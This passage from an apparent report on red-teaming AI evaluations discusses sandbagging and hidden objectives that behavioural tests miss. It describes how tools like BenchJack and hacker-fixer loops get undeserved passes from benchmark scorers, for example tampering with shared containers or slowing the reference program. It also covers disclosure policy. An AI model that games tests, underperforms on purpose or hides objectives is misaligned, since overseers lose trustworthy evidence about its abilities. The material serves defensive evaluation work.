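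A developer could also choose the table's 1% column for convenience when the harm would be intolerable even at 0.01%, and then claim strong evidence from a few hundred prompts. Kaur recommends that developers register the rate they want to detect before they begin, which would prevent this.

According to Kaur, the most important open question is whether adaptive testing can find rare harms with far fewer trials than the formula requires. If it can, Kaur's limit on rare harms would no longer hold. It is already fairly clear that adaptive testing can do this for a scorer's code. A fault that affects one submission in a million would almost never appear in random testing, but an attacker with access to the source may find it in an afternoon by reading the script. The limit therefore applies much more strongly to tests of a model's behaviour than to a red team that can inspect the protocol.

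### The audit gap

Some properties of a model may not show in its behaviour under test. If a model with a hidden objective acts exactly like a model without one during testing, q1 equals q0 and further clean results add no evidence that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their argument on this case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They say that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that AI systems have no hidden objectives, show no early signs of loss of control and have limited ability to cause catastrophe, but that outside evaluators mostly see only what a model does.

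Seth and Sankarapu rank access on five levels, from observing behaviour, through reading documents and two degrees of access to the model's internals, to access embedded in the state. For each law or guideline, they compare the level its evidence requires with the level evaluators can routinely get. The audit gap is the difference between the two. Of the seven cases they discuss most closely, they rate Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, the best and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, the worst. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the inference.

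Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to set limits on bias. The institute can apply this to its own results. If the agent honestly passes 84 tasks, it can solve at least 80. If it passes 70, the institute knows only that it didn't solve 80 in this test, because a sandbagging agent could get the same result.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. Evaluators would read the model's internal activity with simple classifiers called probes, alter parts of that activity to see what causes a behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They don't think such methods can close the gap alone yet, and some of the tests are still impractical on the largest models under the secure conditions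 they propose.

The argument is convincing for a model that conceals a property perfectly, but real models may not do so. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough for METR to detect it, and the researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' exercise identified all three saboteurs from behavioural tests, although those models weren't trying to hide. When concealment is imperfect, q1 is higher than q0 and a clean test provides some evidence, though not proof. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. However, METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

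Internal evidence can be unreliable too. A probe may give the same result every time, and altering part of the model may have the predicted effect, even if what the evaluators are examining isn't what makes the model safe. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that agreement between three methods is better evidence than a result from any one, and that governments should narrow the claims they ask for if a pilot shows that the methods don't work. The reply is reasonable, but three methods tested on the same unrepresentative examples could all fail together.

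Their survey of laws is weaker than their central argument. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text, and their ratings depend partly on judgement. They also estimated the available access from voluntary agreements made in 2024 and 2025, leaving out special arrangements. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give some evaluators access to training data and intermediate versions of models, so the gap at that company may now be smaller.

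Much of the gap disappears when the target is a protocol. A script does not behave differently because somebody is testing it, and the institute can let a red team read every line and see its records of discarded runs. The red team could therefore provide strong evidence about the script and the count of passes. It could provide only weak evidence that an agent with 70 passes had performed as well as it could, unless the developer also let the team fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity.

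## Testing continuously as models and protocols change

A red team's results apply to one version of a protocol and to the attackers who tried it, and both go out of date. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Before its release, people and AI models reviewed the tasks and tested them for exploits. Within months, its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. An audit in *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 tasks. About 12 of these had become faulty without anyone editing them, because the software packages, websites or online services they relied on had changed.

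### When to test again

The passage of time is therefore a reason to test again, even if the sponsor has changed nothing. The other triggers are events that someone can notice the day they happen.

| Trigger | What can go wrong | Smallest useful retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stronger model | It finds shortcuts that earlier models missed, or valid solutions that the scorer rejects | An automated attack using the new model, and a person reading its unexpected failures |
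| A changed scorer or task | The change opens a new hole or rejects honest work | Honest solutions, old breaks and a fresh attack |
| New tools, agent software or network access | The agent can reach answers or outsiders, or the scorer no longer recognises finished work | A check of the network barriers, and a count of attempts made against attempts scored |
| An incident, at the sponsor or elsewhere | The same flaw exists in the sponsor's protocol | A test for that flaw in every protocol that shares the component |
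| Elapsed time | Outside software or data has changed | A rerun of the known working solution to every task |

A scorer that worked well before can fail with new agent software. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking, ran nine models on an airline customer service test with two scaffolds, one written for the test and one for general use. The general scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower on tasks that involved the airline's database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that this scaffold often ended conversations in a way that never started the scorer. Only 51% of its attempts were scored, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu scored the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

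Each trigger needs a precise definition. For example, the institute could call a model "stronger" if it solves at least five more of the 30 practice tasks than any earlier model. Without such a rule, a busy evaluation team could skip retesting by deciding that the latest model is much like the last one.

### The pipeline in order

A full red-team exercise is too expensive to repeat after every trigger. Much of the routine work can run automatically, in this order:

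1. **Static checks.** Software searches the protocol's code and settings for known bad patterns, such as a scorer that runs an agent's text as code.
2. **Automated attack.** In an isolated copy of the protocol, an AI agent tries to get passes without doing the tasks.
3. **Reproduction.** Another person or program repeats each successful attack on a clean copy.
4. **Repair.** A person or coding agent fixes the cause. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench only hid the symptom, for example by accepting a wider range of answers.
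5. **Honest solutions.** Several different correct solutions have to pass the repaired scorer, and known wrong ones have to fail.
6. **Regression tests.** The sponsor runs every old break again, because a new repair can undo an earlier one.
7. **Transcript review.** An AI monitor and a person read transcripts of real evaluation runs to look for breaks that the attacks did not find.
8. **Human escalation.** A person decides any case in which the task is ambiguous, the repair would change what the task asks, or the break could reverse a published decision.

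A repair that causes honest solutions to be rejected or fails the regression tests needs more work. One that passes both checks should undergo a new automated attack before the sponsor puts it into use. Results from BenchJack, a program by Wang and colleagues that attacks benchmarks, support this extra step.

### BenchJack's three stages

BenchJack begins by finding how the evaluation starts, which code assigns scores, where the tasks and answers are, and where anything the agent controls reaches the scorer. It also lists every task so that it can later count how many each flaw affects.

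In the flaw scan, the agent looks for each of the eight flaw classes and records the location, severity and affected tasks for every flaw it finds. Standard code-scanning tools flag possible flaws, but the agent still has to read the surrounding code because predefined rules are poor at finding logic errors.

In the last stage, exploit construction, BenchJack writes an attack, runs it and revises it to pass more tasks. A validation step then checks that the attack did not alter the benchmark beforehand, and records only the tasks the attack passed.

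Wang and colleagues report 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks, and that BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how badly a protocol is broken.

In a further experiment, a coding agent repaired each benchmark once, and BenchJack then attacked the repaired version. This table shows the share of tasks that BenchJack passed without doing them.

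| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before repair | New attack after one repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
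| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four repairs cut the rate by more than half, even though the original attacks almost entirely stopped working on the repaired benchmarks. A sponsor that ran only regression tests would have concluded that nearly all the repairs had worked.

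Wang and colleagues then put the four more securely designed benchmarks through three rounds of attack and repair. The rate fell below 10% on all four and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they may well have missed the same flaws.

### Why repairs fail when the agent and scorer share an environment

Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the same container where the agent has been working with administrator rights. One repair put a secret random code before and after the test output so that the scorer could recognise genuine results. The agent could still replace software that the tests depended on, so false results appeared between the genuine codes. Another check in the same container would have the same weakness, because the agent can alter whatever performs it.

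Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a repair holds is whether the material the scorer reads comes from a user account, process or container other than the agent's. For example, the repairs to SWE-bench Pro made the working folder read-only, sent output to a separate place, blocked network access and moved the interpretation of results outside the container. The new attack passed 23% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 80% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It passed none of the 465 SWE-bench Pro tasks in projects that do not use Python.

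Separation does not fix every flaw. The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the tasks reuse public competition data, so an agent with internet access could still work out the answers from the original data. OSWorld's repaired scorer required an agent to take several actions before declaring a task impossible, but did not check that those actions did anything.

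When a break depends on a shared environment, the sponsor should rebuild that part of the protocol before spending money on small repairs. The institute could copy each submission out of the agent's container, delete the container and run the script in a new one. It would then have to tightly restrict how any submitted code runs, so that the problem doesn't move to the new container.

### An attacker, a repairer and an honest solver

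BenchJack's repair loop has an attacker and a defender. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) adds an agent that tries to do the tasks honestly.

The researchers first measured how common the problem was, using 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. They gave each task to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with an instruction to find a shortcut, but the models could not see the scorer's code. An AI judge then read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified a quarter as honest solutions. The other 3,632 were successful attacks on 323 tasks, or 16% of all the tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 of these 323 tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

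The models found shortcuts in 13 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack passed every Terminal-Bench task it tried. BenchJack could read the code and directly targeted a flaw in shared infrastructure, which probably explains most of the difference.

The loop works on one task at a time, after a check that the solver can pass the original version. Each round has three steps:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the scorer without doing the task, and each new attempt can draw on the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
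2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the scorer to block it. It can instead declare that the hacker solved the task honestly.
3. The solver tries to do the task properly. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. Both trials below used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, as the hacker and fixer, and stronger models for the final tests.

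KernelBench tasks require code that performs calculations quickly on graphics processors, and the score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 attack strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro carry them out in 133 attempts. The success rate was 62% before the repairs and 0% afterwards. When models had to devise their own attacks, the success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

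These figures all come from one task, multiplying square matrices. The loop had worked on all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level, but Zhong and colleagues argue that testing one is enough because all 100 share a scorer with no task-specific rules. This is a good argument when attacks target the scorer's code, but three of the 15 strategies exploit the mathematics of particular problems, such as a correct answer that is always close to zero. Success on matrix multiplication is weak evidence that the repaired scorer would stop those strategies on the tasks where they work best.

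Terminal-Bench was a harder test because its tasks and scorers vary. On 77 tasks, the success rate of eight published attacks discovered by people fell from 50% to 39%, and the success rate of attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised without hints fell from 39% to 17%. These averages understate how exposed the tasks remained, since 92% of them were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight published attacks.

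### What source access and shared repairs added

Zhong and colleagues showed the scorer's code to the hacker inside the loop, but not to the attackers in the final tests. They also let fixers share repairs to common code across tasks. To measure the effect of each measure, they reran the loop without one or both. The Terminal-Bench starting figures below differ slightly from those above because they combine several runs.

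| Hacker in the loop | Shared repairs | KernelBench: published attacks that work | Terminal-Bench: published attacks that work | Terminal-Bench: honest attempts that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loop | No | 62% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Blind | No | 52% | — | — |
| Blind | Yes | 6% | 56.2% | 77.0% |
| Source-aware | No | 2% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Source-aware | Yes | 0% | 39.5% | 64.8% |

Source access helped because the hacker could look for weak points instead of guessing. On one KernelBench task, it found that a submission could raise its score by making the reference program slower, and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 blind attempts on that task used this method.

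On Terminal-Bench, repairs built against a blind hacker, one without source access, seem to have made the published attacks more effective. After an AI judge removed honest solutions from the count, the attacks' success rate was 42.9% before the repairs and 50.7% after them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the blind hacker never tried this type of attack, so the fixer added new machinery without protecting it against such attacks. They recommend giving the hacker source access for most of the loop and using a blind hacker for the final rounds, so that the repaired scorer is also tested against the kind of attacker it will encounter in use.

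Shared repairs saved the fixers from solving the same problem repeatedly. Over the KernelBench run, fixers working on 45 tasks contributed 171 changes to the common pool. The 15 changes kept in the final scorer for the matrix task all came from 13 other tasks. The institute could expect a similar benefit because its 200 tasks use one script.

### The repair that blocked honest work

To save money on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the benchmark's reference solution as the honest solver. The reference solution never uses the standard method for submitting custom graphics code, which the task instructions demonstrate. The fixer blocked that method along with the attacks, and the reference solution still passed. The loop's final scorer rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, although 98% and 90% of those attempts, respectively, had passed before the repairs.

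In round 11, a fixer tested the standard method, found that it failed and narrowed the repair. Within two rounds, the broad version was back in the matrix task, imported again from the shared pool. Sharing can spread a bad repair as efficiently as a good one, so the sponsor should run the honest solutions after every import.

After the loop finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and told it to relax the checks responsible. Honest pass rates rose to 98% and 92%, and the published attacks still failed. The headline result, 0% attack success with honest work still passing, therefore includes a correction made outside the loop. Relaxing the round 5 scorer in the same way raised the success rate of published attacks from 5% to 41%, so regression tests are just as necessary when a change makes a scorer more lenient as when it makes it stricter.

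The Terminal-Bench run used an AI model as its honest solver and did less damage, with honest passes falling from 76% to 65%. In a task to debug a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that also rejected legitimate changes to it. If repairs had the same proportional effect at the institute, an agent with 84 honest passes would score only 72, and the institute would wrongly decide against extra safeguards.

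A sponsor should keep a varied collection of honest solutions from people and from several companies' models, along with wrong answers that look right. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a benchmark about software vulnerabilities, recommends checking a repaired task with an input that triggers the intended flaw and with others that do not. It also recommends checking which versions of the software the task uses. Tasks whose intended flaw remains uncertain should be rebuilt or removed.

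### What automation misses

An automated loop can repair only the flaws its attacker finds. On Terminal-Bench, the repairs cut the success rate of attacks devised by a model by more than half, but cut the success rate of attacks discovered by people by only about a fifth. The loop had fitted the scorer to the kind of attacker it trained against. Zhong and colleagues reply that models of the same generation tend to produce the same attacks, so a loop with an up-to-date attacker should catch most of what a tested model would try. Their argument is plausible for models, but not for a developer who wants to manipulate the result. It also implies that the protection weakens when a new generation of models arrives.

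To check for overfitting, the sponsor should keep one set of attacks, and one model from a different company, out of the repair process and use them only for the final test. Once a fixer has seen a held-back attack, the sponsor needs to replace it.

Some flaws lie outside the code. Buchanan and colleagues found that two agent programs running GPT-5.4 differed by 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench under the standard time limit, and that a longer limit closed the gap. An attacker looking for undeserved passes would not notice this flaw, because a time limit that is too short causes undeserved failures. The human red team also still needs to check whether the tasks fit the claim and whether staff discard inconvenient runs, since automated attacks don't test for either.

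A few tasks have no adequate repair, so the sponsor has to redesign or drop them. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. The scorer runs inside the container, where it cannot distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

### The cost of false alarms

Buchanan and colleagues also measured how well their AI auditors identified faulty tasks. Compared with the final list of 28 repaired tasks, the auditors had 57% precision and 71% recall. That corresponds to flagging about 35 tasks, 20 of them on the list, and missing the other eight. These rates probably overstate the auditors' accuracy, because the auditors helped compile the list.

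At the same rates, the institute's 200 tasks would produce about 79 flags, 34 of them false. If a specialist needs two hours to check each flag, the false ones alone would take nearly nine working days. The greater danger is that nobody checks the flags and a coding agent "repairs" the 34 sound tasks, making some of them reject honest work.

False alarms are a bigger problem in transcript review, because real hacks are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 transcripts contain a hack, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 59 transcripts, of which only nine, or 15%, will contain a hack. The institute can still use this monitor to choose which transcripts people read, but should not use it to change marks.

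Cheap AI auditors often disagreed about which Terminal-Bench tasks had been broken by changes in outside software. Buchanan and colleagues therefore detect such faults by rerunning the reference solution, which gives a clear pass or fail.

### Version numbers and old results

When a sponsor repairs a protocol, scores can change even if the models do not. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) ran GPT-4 on the original and corrected versions of a two-year-old test of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected version. Anyone who compared a score from the original test with one from the corrected test would have mistaken this eight-point difference for progress in AI.

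Every result therefore needs a version number that identifies what produced it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives each release a manifest, a file that lists the exact versions of the tasks, code, websites and machine images. When its maintainers make a correction, they publish a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged. They advise comparing results only within one release.

Only some changes need a new version. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for protecting power grids, requires one for any change to the labels, the metrics or how the data is split, but existing results remain valid after additions. The institute might adapt this rule as follows.

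| Change | New version? | What happens to old results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An optional set of tasks with its own score | No | They stand |
| The script now accepts a valid format that it used to reject | Yes | The institute rescores saved submissions |
| A task gains a missing file or instruction | Yes | The institute reruns that task |
| Agents get more time or another tool | Yes | The institute reruns all the tasks |
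| The threshold moves from 40% | Yes | The counts stand, and the institute reviews each recommendation |

The division between rescoring and rerunning comes from *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules. A corrected scorer can mark a model's old answers if the model would have seen exactly the same task. If the repair changes what the model sees or has to decide, the old answers belong to a different task, so the test has to be rerun. For example, one airline test had an ambiguous rule about how to allocate baggage. Telling models to choose the cheapest allocation would remove the ambiguity but create a new task.

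When a protocol changes, the sponsor can reuse some saved attacks but has to rerun others. Zhong and colleagues could rescore the same attacks against each version of the KernelBench scorer because the attackers had never seen the scorer or learned whether they had passed. An attacker who gets feedback would respond differently to the new version, so the sponsor has to run that attack again.

Rescoring can introduce errors of its own. Liu rescored saved attempts from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with newer versions of its scorer. On telecoms tasks, the new code failed to recognise how four files had been recorded, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points. The program printed these scores without warning of the problem. On airline tasks, changes to the criteria reversed 77 of 800 marks, in both directions. Even a correct and well-publicised repair to the banking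 tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

The institute can catch many such errors by running both the old and new scorers on saved submissions. It first runs the old scorer and confirms that the marks match those on record. It then runs the new scorer, lists every mark that changed, and has a person read examples of marks that rose and marks that fell. Liu recommends publishing this list with the new scores. The old scores should remain in the record with their version number, since earlier decisions were based on them.

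If old submissions can't be rescored, the institute can run the same agents under both versions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) calls these agents anchors and recommends using the same tasks for both versions where possible. Suppose an older agent passed 70 tasks under version 1 and a newer one passes 84 under version 2. The institute runs the older agent under version 2, and it passes 79. The difference of 14 then splits into two parts:

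84 − 70 = (79 − 70) + (84 − 79) = 9 + 5.

Nine of the extra passes came from the repaired protocol and five from the newer agent. The agent's five could easily be due to chance, so the institute should repeat both runs before it reports any progress.

One anchor is not enough, because repairs affect agents unequally. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repairs. The rankings barely changed (correlation 0.958), but Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than the general trend and rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so only strong agents could benefit. The institute should use both a weak and a strong anchor, and should not add a fixed number of points to every old score.

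A repair can also change what a threshold means. The trend across the 19 agents was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

with both scores in percentage points. If the institute's repairs had the same effect, an agent that used to score 38% would now score about 42% and cross the threshold without having changed. This may be right, if the old protocol was hiding some of the agent's ability. It may also mean that the institute chose 40% to suit the old, harder version. The institute should decide which is the case, and record its decision, before it sees any new agent's result.

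### A year for the 200-task institute

The institute's full red-team exercise takes 105 person-days. The other amounts in this schedule are illustrative and bring the total to 180.

| When | Work | Person-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every month | Run the known working solution to all 200 tasks, test the network barriers, and compare the number of attempts made with the number scored | 12 |
| January | Full exercise with blind and source-aware teams, an insider, new planted flaws and some new members | 105 |
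| February and March | Repair the breaks, have the red team retest the repairs, release a new version, and run a weak and a strong anchor under both versions | 20 |
| April, July and October | Automated attack with the strongest available model, first with the scorer's code and then without it, followed by repairs, honest solutions and regression tests | 18 |
| November | Plant flaws in a copy to measure what the automated pipeline misses, and replace the held-back attacks | 5 |
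| Any time | Reserve for triggers | 20 |

The institute also runs static checks, honest solutions and regression tests whenever somebody edits the protocol. These take little staff time once set up. Transcript review belongs in each evaluation's budget, because the institute has to do it before publishing a count.

When a trigger occurs, the institute does the relevant work earlier than planned. If a much stronger model appears in May, the institute runs the automated attack scheduled for July in May and uses part of the reserve for a competing elicitation team. After an incident at another organisation, the institute checks within days whether it also uses the component involved.

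A trigger may also occur during an evaluation. The institute should normally finish on the version it started with and name that version in its report, because switching partway would mix results from two versions in one count. If the trigger is a break that could move the count across 80, or any action outside the test environment, the institute should stop the evaluation and start again after the repair.

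## Deciding which findings to publish

A red team's findings matter to people outside the sponsor's organisation, including officials who rely on the protocol's earlier results and evaluators whose protocols have the same flaw. But some details would help a developer or a model cheat. The sponsor can usually warn outsiders who need to know without revealing the attack, because different parts of a finding can go to different audiences.

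### Four parts and four audiences

A report on a break may contain up to four things: that a flaw exists, how large its effect is, how to exploit it, and the test content (the tasks, the reference answers and any secret scoring code). Its possible audiences, from widest to narrowest, are the public, affected maintainers, vetted evaluators, and only the sponsor and its contracted red team. Affected maintainers look after protocols or tools with the same flaw. Vetted evaluators are outsiders whose identity and conflicts of interest the sponsor has checked.

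These defaults are a suggestion for the institute with 200 tasks.

| Part of the finding | Audience before a repair | Audience after a repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a flaw exists | Public | Public |
| How large its effect is | Public if people rely on a result it could change; otherwise affected maintainers | Public |
| How to exploit it | Affected maintainers | Vetted evaluators, and the public 30 days later unless there is a reason to wait |
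| Test content | Sponsor alone | Sponsor alone, until it retires the tasks |

The public hears about the flaw early because a warning protects people even before the flaw is fixed. People who read a faulty score can give it less weight the same day, whereas users of faulty software may have no safe alternative until a fix arrives.

Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, began a trial of early notice in July 2025, in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw. On 3 November 2026, the list included six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix. Willis (2025) explained the trial by pointing out that when one company sends a repair to another, users remain exposed until they install it.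 Benchmarks have the same problem, since an institute that runs its own copy of a scorer stays exposed until it updates that copy.

Describing a flaw sometimes reveals how to exploit it. For example, anyone who reads that a scorer passes blank submissions knows how to cheat it. In such cases, an early notice should name only the affected component and the size of the effect.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

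In coordinated disclosure, the finder first sends the maintainer a private report with the evidence and a proposed publication date. The maintainer confirms the flaw and works on a repair. If the maintainer doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an outside body that helps finders and maintainers reach each other. The finder publishes when the repair is out or the deadline arrives, so a maintainer can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

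Two prominent finders of software flaws shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero dropped a rule that had given companies up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. Three days after Project Zero's post, Anthropic announced new terms for the flaws its Claude models find in other people's software, set out in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, but the company keeps the right to publish, for example when it sees a public interest in doing so.

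| Policy | Deadline | Technical details after a fix | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | At the deadline, fixed or not | Rare exceptions, mainly for hardware |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws; 45 for others; 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | Usually 30 days after the fix | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; 7 for flaws in active use |
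| OpenAI | None by default | Case by case | Not needed |

Deadlines have been shortened in response to AI. A long period of secrecy made sense when the finder was probably the only person who knew about the flaw. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic now sees more cases of someone else finding the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a serious fault in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but outsiders who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours.

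The longer the deadline, the more likely it is that someone else will find the flaw before it is published. Suppose 20 other parties are searching, and each has a 5% chance of finding it within 90 days. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Over 30 days, at the same rate, it is 1 − 0.95^(20/3), or about 29%. These numbers are invented, and real searches would not be independent, but more searchers or better tools make it harder to keep a flaw secret for long.

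A short disclosure deadline doesn't give maintainers more time or staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that software companies warned Project Zero against an immediate switch, because it could expose unfixed flaws and lead some companies to stop trying. They also feared having to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. That share may rise because fixes lag behind reports, but finding flaws has become easier than fixing them.

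Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether serious flaws need a shorter deadline. Project Zero thinks severity affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good reason to use the same deadline for publishing attack details regardless of severity. But when the flaw is in an evaluation, severity also determines how much people are harmed by relying on the result in the meantime. The institute can therefore keep one deadline for the details and warn people sooner when a flaw could change a decision.

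If a flaw is in a component that others use, the institute could give its maintainers 30 days to fix it before publishing, or seven if a tested model has already exploited it. A maintainer who is making progress could get one 14-day extension. If a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, the institute could contact a coordinator, as Anthropic plans to do. Many benchmarks come from academic groups whose members have moved on to other work, so the institute's report to the maintainers should include a proposed repair and several honest solutions that the repaired scorer has to accept.

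### Flaw reports for evaluations

People who find a flaw in an AI system often have no obvious place to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes to receive them, and sharing between developers. These would help with flaws in evaluations too. Sharing is probably the most useful, because benchmark builders reuse one another's code and a flaw in one scorer may exist in dozens of copies.

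Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had suggested a narrower arrangement, in which model developers would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. When a university maintains the benchmark, an exchange limited to developers could leave out the people who have to repair the scorer.

A report on a flaw in an evaluation protocol could have these fields:

- the protocol or component, and its exact version;
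- the claim and any current decision that the flaw affects;
- whether scores come out too high or too low, and on how many tasks;
- the class of flaw, such as a scorer that accepts evidence the agent could have altered;
- the steps that reproduce the flaw on a clean copy;
- examples from the test, in a separate file;
- other organisations known to use the component;
- who has received the report, when, and the proposed publication date.

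The finder can then send the same report to several audiences, leaving out the fields each audience shouldn't see. The form is less useful if a benchmark accepts reports only through a public issue tracker, because reporting a flaw there also publishes it. Maintainers should offer a private address as well.

### Whether evaluation flaws are harder to fix

Much of the case for publishing software flaws depends on how easily people can fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether the same case holds for AI research that somebody could misuse. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

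Attackers gain little from a published finding if they already know it, would soon discover it, or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can apply the finding but could not have made it themselves. Defenders gain if publication tells them something new and leads more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute.

Software flaws are good candidates for publication by these tests. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that weaknesses exploited by AI will on average be harder to fix, because many of them are ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice,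 a useful habit that no software update can change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Some flaws in evaluations are easier to fix than others. An institute that holds the only copy of a scoring script can replace it in a day, though many first repairs fail under a new attack. Once an answer has entered a model's training data, the institute can't make the model forget it and has to write a new task. A developer's habit of submitting the most convenient of several runs is a social problem, and a rule against it works only if someone enforces it. Old scores also stay in papers and on company websites after the maintainer has repaired the test.

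If a flaw is hard to fix, that is a reason to keep the method of exploiting it private for longer, because attackers will have more time to use it. It is also a reason to announce the flaw itself sooner, because knowing about it is the best protection readers will have. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about deliberate misuse of technology, where people often can't act on a warning. But someone who learns that a score is unreliable can look for other evidence or wait for a new test.

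Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish a flaw should disregard the common defence that somebody else will soon publish it, and should ask instead what rule the whole field should follow. The chance that attackers will find the flaw themselves still matters, because secrecy gives no protection against those who do. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that attackers can train a system against a published detector, which is a reason to keep the details of transcript monitors private.

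### What others have published and withheld

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises on AI models and found no standard for reporting them. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were public in only three of the six. In one, the organisers released all 38,961 attacks. Where an exercise concerned national security, the organisers kept the specifics private.

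More recent cases differ just as much.

| Case | Existence and effect | Method | Reason or circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BenchJack | Public | Public, including the attack tool | To help benchmark builders check their own work |
| Terminal Wrench | Public | Public, with 3,632 recorded attacks | To give others a basis for repairs |
| ChatGPT Agent | Public after a fix | Described only by class | A government team and the developer worked together |
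| NIST exercise | Known only through the press | Unpublished, apart from examples in the press | Reportedly political |
| Apollo Research | Decided for each project | Decided for each project | Each project starts at the highest secrecy level |

Wang and colleagues released BenchJack publicly and also packaged it as an add-on for commercial coding agents. Their paper prints a nine-line attack on SWE-bench. A skilled attacker gained little from this because the benchmark's code and the cheating incident the attack starts from were already public, but a less skilled developer who wants a better score gained more. Releasing the tool was still reasonable, in part because new benchmarks appear every month and their builders can't check each one by hand. The case for publishing is much weaker for a secret test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker has no other way to read its code.

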